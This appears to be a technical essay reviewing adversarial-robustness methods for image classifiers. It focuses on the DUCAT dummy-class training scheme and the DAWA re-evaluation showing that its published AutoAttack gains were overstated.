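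The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far passes Tramèr's check. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its clean errors, false alarms and missed attacks from 100%. Here these are 7.0%, 5.6% and 57.2%, which leaves about 30%. The true figure could be higher because some errors may overlap, but it can't be much above 40%. That is quite believable for a detector, and still below the 46.74% that PGD training with copied labels reaches on the same type of network without rejecting any inputs. But the verifier's system answers more clean images correctly, about 88% against 83%.

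### What a rejection costs

Whether a rejection counts as success depends on what happens next. Hosseini and colleagues give the examples of a medical test, which a doctor can repeat, and a self-driving car, which can hand control to the driver. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) likewise starts from applications where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, and trains a classifier together with the region of images on which it should abstain. But *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves for two classes that, however this region is chosen, more robustness means worse performance on unperturbed data.

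Rejecting images also affects people whom nobody is attacking. Suppose an attacker has altered one image in every thousand, and the system rejects 5.6% of clean images and 43% of attacked ones, as the verifier does. Out of 100,000 images, it rejects about 5,600 clean ones and 43 attacked ones. More than 99% of the rejections are false alarms, and a person has to look at all of them.

An attacker may also want the image to be rejected. Someone who defaces a stop sign gains something if the car's classifier stops giving answers. A detector's robust accuracy doesn't reflect this, because a rejected image counts the same as a correctly classified one.

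On MNIST, Tramèr found that a classifier trained with TRADES gave the correct digit for 94% of images attacked at a budget of 0.25. Under a weaker attack at a budget of 0.28, the network with the outlier class rejected 99.91% of images and gave the correct digit for 0.01%. It has one class for all attacked images, so a perturbed 7 and a perturbed 1 get the same answer.

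## A paired dummy class for every class

A network with a single outlier class gives no answer when it detects an attack. Wang and colleagues avoid this with DUCAT (dummy classes-based adversarial training), which adds one dummy class for each real class. If the network puts a photograph in the dummy class for cats, the program still answers "cat". DUCAT assumes that clean and adversarial images should not have to share a class, which makes it the most direct challenge to the copied label. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was well ahead of other methods that used the same network and training images. However, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested it with an attack that takes the dummy classes into account and found it less robust than plain PGD training.

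### Images that defeat every method

The case for DUCAT begins with test images that several robust networks all get wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of four methods: PGD training, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT. MART adds a term similar to the one in TRADES for images that the network already misclassifies. Consistency-AT trains the network to make similar predictions on attacked versions of two differently altered copies of the same photograph. They then attacked every test image with ten steps of PGD. For more than 80% of the images, the four networks either all resisted the attack or all failed. Up to 40% of the adversarial examples fooled all four.

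This is much more agreement than chance would produce. Each network failed on 46% to 48% of the images, so if the failures were independent, all four would fail on only about 5% of the images. The networks also tended to confuse the same classes. Wang and colleagues then made adversarial examples against one network and tried them on the other three. Those that fooled the first network were far more likely to fool the others than those that didn't.

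They conclude that something common to all four methods is at fault, and they blame the assumption that a perturbed image belongs in the same class as the original. But the four methods also share their 50,000 training images, network design and perturbation budget, any of which could produce the overlap.

The 40% probably includes images that the networks misclassify even without the attack. The four networks misclassified 17% to 22% of the unperturbed test images, and an image that is already misclassified will nearly always count as a failure under attack too.

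The photographs also differ in difficulty. Dong and colleagues found that separately trained networks rank the training images in nearly the same order of difficulty, and Zhang and Evans found that the images that leading classifiers get wrong are unusually ambiguous to people. All four methods would misclassify hard photographs whatever labels the training used.

The shared label cannot be the whole explanation, because a larger network or more data also helps. With a wide 28-layer network, the average failure rate of the same four methods under the same attack falls from 47.3% to 43.2%. Wang and colleagues quote an earlier network that trained with TRADES on synthetic images and failed on only 36.65% of the test images, even under AutoAttack. The leading network of Bartoldson and colleagues, also trained with TRADES, fails on 26.3%. TRADES asks for the same prediction on a clean image and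 its perturbed version, a demand that Wang and colleagues call too strict. So if 40% of the test images really do defeat a ResNet-18 every time, a network trained with that demand can still classify at least a third of them correctly under attack.

The copied label is also still right for most of these images, as far as people can tell. The labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 7% of attacked test images no longer match their labels, far below 40%.

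TRADES doesn't put the one-hot label on adversarial examples, yet models trained with it fail on mostly the same images, so the certainty of the copied label is unlikely to be the reason for the failures. This result doesn't weaken the broader complaint, that an image and its adversarial version should not have to share a class, because TRADES also trains the model to put both in the same class.

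### Failed images whose outputs barely change

Wang and Liu, who also worked on DUCAT, later proposed a different explanation for the failures in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). They measured how far a perturbation moves a network's logits, using the mean squared difference between the logits for the clean and perturbed images. In an ordinary network under random noise, the logits moved further on images the network then misclassified than on those it classified correctly. In a network trained and attacked with PGD, the logits moved less on the images that the attack caused the network to misclassify. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with other networks.

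Wang and Liu infer that adversarial training has learned the failed images too well. They think the network treats the perturbation on these images as noise and discards the information in it, which leaves the decision boundary too close to those images.

A small change in the logits doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned an image well, though. Suppose the network gives one photograph logits of 8 for cat and 2 for dog, and the attack changes them to 5 and 4. The answer is still "cat", and the mean squared change is 6.5. A second photograph starts at 3 for cat and 2.5 for dog, and the attack changes these to 2.5 and 3. The answer is now "dog", although the mean squared change is only 0.25. The second image failed because its two logits were already close before the attack, as one would expect for a hard image. The measurement is consistent with both Wang and Liu's explanation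 and this simpler one.

Their remedy, Robust Perception Adversarial Training, keeps the copied one-hot label on the adversarial example and adds a second term to the loss. For an image $x$, its adversarial example $x'$ and the point $\tilde{x}$ halfway between them, the extra term is the mean squared difference between

$$\frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{0.5} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{0.5}$$

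where $z$ stands for the logits. The term is zero when the logits change at a steady rate along the way. If the attack lowers the cat logit from 6 to 2, the halfway image should have a cat logit of 4.

With PGD training on a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose by 0.35 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.15. These changes are about as small as those from many soft-label methods, and they don't show which explanation of the failures is right. Wang and Liu cite DUCAT among earlier work on the trade-off but leave it out of their results tables.

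### Twenty outputs for ten classes

For a dataset with $C$ classes, DUCAT gives the network's final layer $2C$ outputs, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty. Outputs 1 to 10 are the real classes and outputs 11 to 20 are their dummy classes, so the dummy class for class $y$ is $y + C$. The softmax runs over all twenty.

Each training label can put probability on two outputs, the real class and its dummy class, and Wang and colleagues call this a two-hot label. A clean image gets a share $\beta_1$ on its real class and the remaining $1-\beta_1$ on the dummy class. An adversarial example gets a share $\beta_2$ on the dummy class and $1-\beta_2$ on the real one. The loss for one image is

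$$\alpha\left[-\beta_1 \log p_y(x) - (1-\beta_1)\log p_{y+C}(x)\right] + (1-\alpha)\left[-\beta_2 \log p_{y+C}(x') - (1-\beta_2)\log p_y(x')\right]$$

The first bracket is the cross-entropy on the clean image $x$, the second is the cross-entropy on the adversarial example $x'$, and the weight $\alpha$ balances them. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ in all their main experiments. With these settings, a photograph of a cat has the following targets.

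| Output | Clean cat | Adversarial cat |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.75 | 0 |
| Dummy cat | 0.25 | 1 |
| Each other real class | 0 | 0 |
| Each other dummy class | 0 | 0 |

The adversarial example still has a one-hot label. The probability of 1 has moved from "cat" to "dummy cat", so the model is trained to be as certain as it was with the copied label.

Suppose the network gives the clean photograph a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.2 for dummy cat, and the adversarial example 0.1 for cat and 0.5 for dummy cat. By the $p - t$ rule, the gradients on the clean image are −0.15 for cat and −0.05 for dummy cat, so training raises both logits. On the adversarial example they are +0.1 for cat and −0.5 for dummy cat, so training lowers the cat logit even though "cat" would be a correct final answer. To satisfy both labels, the network has to distinguish altered images from clean ones.

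The targets for the two cat outputs add up to 1 for both the clean image and the adversarial one, so neither label allows for a perturbed cat that has come to look partly like a dog. DUCAT therefore addresses only the complaint that the network has to recognise clean and attacked images by the same features, not the complaints that the copied label is wrong or overconfident for ambiguous images. With two outputs, the network can in principle recognise clean cats by faint patterns and attacked cats by sturdier ones. This works only if attacked images look different from clean ones, which they don't in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

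At test time, the program takes the output with the highest logit. If that output's number is above $C$, the program subtracts $C$, so "dummy cat" becomes "cat". It doesn't add the two probabilities for each class. It therefore labels a photograph with 0.30 for cat, 0.25 for dummy cat and 0.35 for dog as a dog, even though the two cat probabilities add up to 0.55.

Wang and colleagues train the network for 130 epochs. On CIFAR-10, they use ordinary adversarial training for the first 104 and switch to DUCAT, which uses these labels, at epoch 105, when the learning rate drops for the second time. When DUCAT began at epoch 100, the network became so specialised in resisting the ten-step PGD attack used in training that its accuracy was up to 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. When it began at epoch 120, the network had too little time left to learn, and both clean and robust accuracy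 were lower. Because DUCAT starts late, it can also be used to fine-tune a network that has already been adversarially trained. The extra outputs add less than 20% to the training time.

### Completely separate classes

Wang and colleagues first tried a simpler design, which gave every clean image a one-hot label on its real class and every adversarial example a one-hot label on its dummy class. The network did very well on clean images and under the ten-step PGD attack, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They conclude that it had learned only to recognise the training attack. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw with single-step attacks.

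At the reported settings, the failed variant and the final method give adversarial examples the same label. They differ only on clean images, where DUCAT puts a quarter of the probability on the dummy class. Wang and colleagues think this helps because it links the two classes, so that when an image is hard to classify, the network can predict the other class in the pair instead of an unrelated one.

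The gradients suggest how the link might work. In the failed variant, a clean cat image always pushes the dummy cat logit down, so the dummy output has to respond to whatever distinguishes an attacked cat from a clean one. In DUCAT, a clean cat image pushes the dummy cat logit up until the dummy class has a third of the real class's probability, so the dummy output also has to respond to ordinary cats and relies less on the traces of one attack. The results changed little when the shares varied within a reasonable range, and were best with $\beta_1$ between 0.7 and 0.8 and $\beta_2$ between 0.9 and 1.

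This failure should also have raised doubts about the tests. A network that sends attacked images to a different output from clean ones can score very highly under PGD without being robust, and a milder form of this problem would be harder to notice.

### The published gains

Wang and colleagues added DUCAT to all four training methods. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. They chose the epoch for each run by its accuracy under ten-step PGD.

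| Training | Clean, original | Clean, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% |
| MART | 77.93% | 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 77.74% | 47.62% | 48.17% |

With PGD training, clean accuracy rose by 5.9 points and robust accuracy by 11.9. Gains this large would be unusual, because nearly every other method improves one and worsens the other, or improves both by a point or two. The most robust of 18 earlier methods that Wang and colleagues list for comparison reached 53.65% under AutoAttack.

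They also combine clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$ into a single score, the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2cr}{c+r}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a network must do well on both to get a high score. PGD training scores 59.8, and PGD training with DUCAT scores 70.6.

Robustness improved much less on datasets with more classes. With PGD training on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 70.71%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 25.02% to 25.20%. On Tiny-ImageNet with a wide 28-layer network, clean accuracy rose by 14.8 points, but robust accuracy fell from 20.00% to 18.65%.

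TRADES hardly benefited. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.9 points and its robust accuracy rose by about half a point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how TRADES makes its adversarial examples. PGD training uses perturbations chosen to raise the cross-entropy on the correct class, while TRADES uses perturbations chosen to change the network's prediction most. They think the TRADES images lie along the decision boundary instead of forming a cluster that a dummy class could capture. The two methods may also conflict, since TRADES trains the network to give the same prediction for clean and attacked images and DUCAT trains it to give different ones.

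Some of DUCAT's gain in clean accuracy may not come from the dummy classes. From epoch 105, DUCAT trains on clean and adversarial images in equal parts, while PGD training uses only adversarial ones. This mixture can raise clean accuracy even with copied labels. The ResNet-18 that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained this way, with fully shared normalisation layers, came within a point of DUCAT's clean accuracy, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. To find out what the dummy classes add, one would have to compare DUCAT with training on copied labels, using the same mixture of images over the same last 26 epochs.

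### A hidden pairing

An attacker who knows that "dummy cat" becomes "cat" will aim for some other class. Wang and colleagues address this in their threat model, which sets out what the attacker is assumed to know. Their attacker has the network's design, parameters, gradients and training data, and can see that it has twenty outputs, but doesn't know which dummy class belongs to which real class. The program makes the conversion outside the network, after the network has finished, and the defender could number the dummy classes in any order. An attacker would have to work out the pairs by sending many queries to the finished system.

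Ten dummy classes can be paired with ten real ones in about 3.6 million ways, but anyone who has the network's parameters can find the right pairing with a few clean images. DUCAT trains the network to give a clean cat a probability of 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dummy cat, so an attacker can run a few clean cats through it and see which dummy class gets the second-highest probability. One or two images per class should be enough to recover all ten pairs, without any queries to the finished system.

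Wang and colleagues describe the paired dummy class as the easiest target for an attack on its real class, and ask whether an attacker could do better by choosing another target. To test this, they picked a random real or dummy class as the target for each image and ran ten steps of PGD towards it.

| Training | Untargeted PGD | Towards a random real class | Towards a random dummy class |
|---|---|---|---|
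| PGD | 51.81% | 73.02% | – |
| PGD with DUCAT | 65.10% | 70.23% | 70.77% |
| Consistency-AT | 53.20% | 74.26% | – |
| Consistency-AT with DUCAT | 66.83% | 72.41% | 72.80% |

They point out that the targeted attacks did less damage to DUCAT than the untargeted one, and conclude that an attacker gains nothing by using them. But an attack on a single random class is weak against any network, as the rows without DUCAT show. A fairer test compares DUCAT with its baseline under the same attack. DUCAT was 13.3 points ahead of PGD training under untargeted PGD, but 2.8 points behind when the attack aimed at a specific real class. Its advantage disappeared once the attack stopped ending up in the paired dummy class. An attack that tried all nine wrong classes and kept the worst result for each image would have been a much harder test.

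### An attack that stops too early

The flaw in the published tests is that the attack and the final score define success differently. AutoAttack treats an attack on a cat as successful when the cat logit is no longer the highest:

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

For DUCAT, the answer is still correct if the highest logit is that of the dummy cat. An attack succeeds only if some other class beats both:

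$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+C}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+C\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose the attack has changed a photograph so that its logits are 3 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. The first expression gives −1, so AutoAttack records a success and stops. The program then converts "dummy cat" to "cat" and counts the image as correctly classified. The second expression gives 2, so a real attack would have to continue until dog passed dummy cat, which might have been easy.

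The gradient also steers the attack towards the dummy class. Suppose the network gives an image 0.50 for cat, 0.40 for dummy cat and 0.05 for dog. To raise the cross-entropy on "cat", an attack weights the gradients of these logits by −0.50, +0.40 and +0.05, so it pushes cat down and dummy cat up, and hardly pushes towards dog. Yu and colleagues call the dummy class a "safe sink" because it absorbs attacks that the defender can then undo.

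The same problem probably affects DUCAT's training. If PGD mostly pushes training images towards their own dummy class, the network is rarely trained to resist a push towards a different animal. That would explain why the re-evaluation found DUCAT less robust than the method it builds on, rather than equally robust.

Yu and colleagues built an attack, DAWA, that tries to lower the scores of both the real class and its dummy class and counts an image as fooled only when the final answer is wrong. They tested it on three of the four DUCAT versions, leaving out TRADES. The table gives their strongest results, from 1,000 steps that include attacks on specific classes. The last column gives the AutoAttack result that Wang and colleagues published for the same training method without dummy classes.

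| Dataset and training | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, without DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% | 46.74% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 57.18% | 31.32% | 47.72% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 46.70% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 25.20% | 10.55% | 25.02% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.66% | 14.21% | 25.39% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 27.44% | 17.33% | 25.00% |

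In every row, the network with dummy classes is less robust than the same method without them. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, adding dummy classes raises the share of test images that fail under attack from 53% to 70%, a difference of 17.2 points. That share would have fallen if the dummy classes had accommodated the images on which every other method fails.

Breaking the defence took little computation. With 100 steps, the attack already reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 32.01%, and after only three steps it had lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did in 4,900. Three other 100-step attacks, all of which aim only at the real class, left accuracy between 62% and 74%.

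A chart in Yu and colleagues' paper gives the PGD version of DUCAT 56.80% accuracy under AutoAttack and 26.42% under DAWA, while the table gives 58.61% and 29.52%. The table's clean, PGD and AutoAttack figures exactly match the averages of Wang and colleagues, so Yu and colleagues probably copied these and ran only the other attacks themselves. The chart may show a single network that they tested with every attack. In both the chart and the table, accuracy is about 30 points lower under DAWA than under AutoAttack.

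The comparison with the baselines isn't perfectly even, because Yu and colleagues didn't run DAWA on networks without dummy classes. However, AutoAttack and the final score use the same definition of success for those networks, and stronger attacks usually lower their accuracy by only a point or two. A better attack would have to lower the PGD baseline's accuracy by 17 points to make it equal to DUCAT's. The DAWA figures are upper limits too, since a stronger attack on DUCAT could lower them further.

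### The score after the re-evaluation

Replacing the AutoAttack figures with those from DAWA changes the combined score substantially. For PGD training with DUCAT, it becomes $2 \times 88.81 \times 29.52 / (88.81 + 29.52)$, or 44.3.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Without DUCAT | With DUCAT, as published | With DUCAT, under DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 59.8 | 70.6 | 44.3 |
| Consistency-AT | 60.7 | 69.8 | 46.4 |
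| MART | 58.4 | 61.9 | 53.3 |

Wang and colleagues also report the ordinary average of clean and robust accuracy, which leads to the same conclusion. For PGD training, the average was 64.8 without DUCAT and 73.7 with it, but the average with DUCAT falls to 59.2 under DAWA.

The re-evaluation concerns only attacked images, so DUCAT's gain in clean accuracy stands. But on CIFAR-10, DUCAT lost between 2.5 and 3 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy that the dummy classes added. Other methods lose less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy they gain. Lowering the weight in TRADES from 6 to 1 on a wide network adds 3.7 points of clean accuracy and loses about 4.5 points under AutoAttack. The AR-AT method of Waseda and colleagues, which uses copied labels and separate normalisation layers, reaches about 88% clean accuracy with a ResNet-18 and keeps close to 49% under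 AutoAttack.

The tradeoff is less steep on CIFAR-100, where the model loses roughly one point of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains. But robust accuracy was only 25% without DUCAT, so the PGD version loses more than half of it, and its combined score falls from 34.7 to 18.4.

The same mistake affects tests of defences with one extra class. In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho et al. (2026) worked out why seven image attacks and one text attack failed against networks with a single "none of the above" class, then adapted the attacks. They found that adding such a class does not by itself solve the problem.

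Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-evaluation or a repaired version of DUCAT. Wang and Liu's later method came out before the re-evaluation and has no dummy classes, so it is not a repair. The natural repair would be to train against an attack that has to beat both the real class and its dummy class. The network would then train on cat images that the attack has pushed all the way to "dog", and would have to learn to assign them to one of its two cat outputs. This is very close to ordinary adversarial training with the copied label, except that the network can choose between two outputs for the same answer. It is not known whether the extra clean accuracy would remain.
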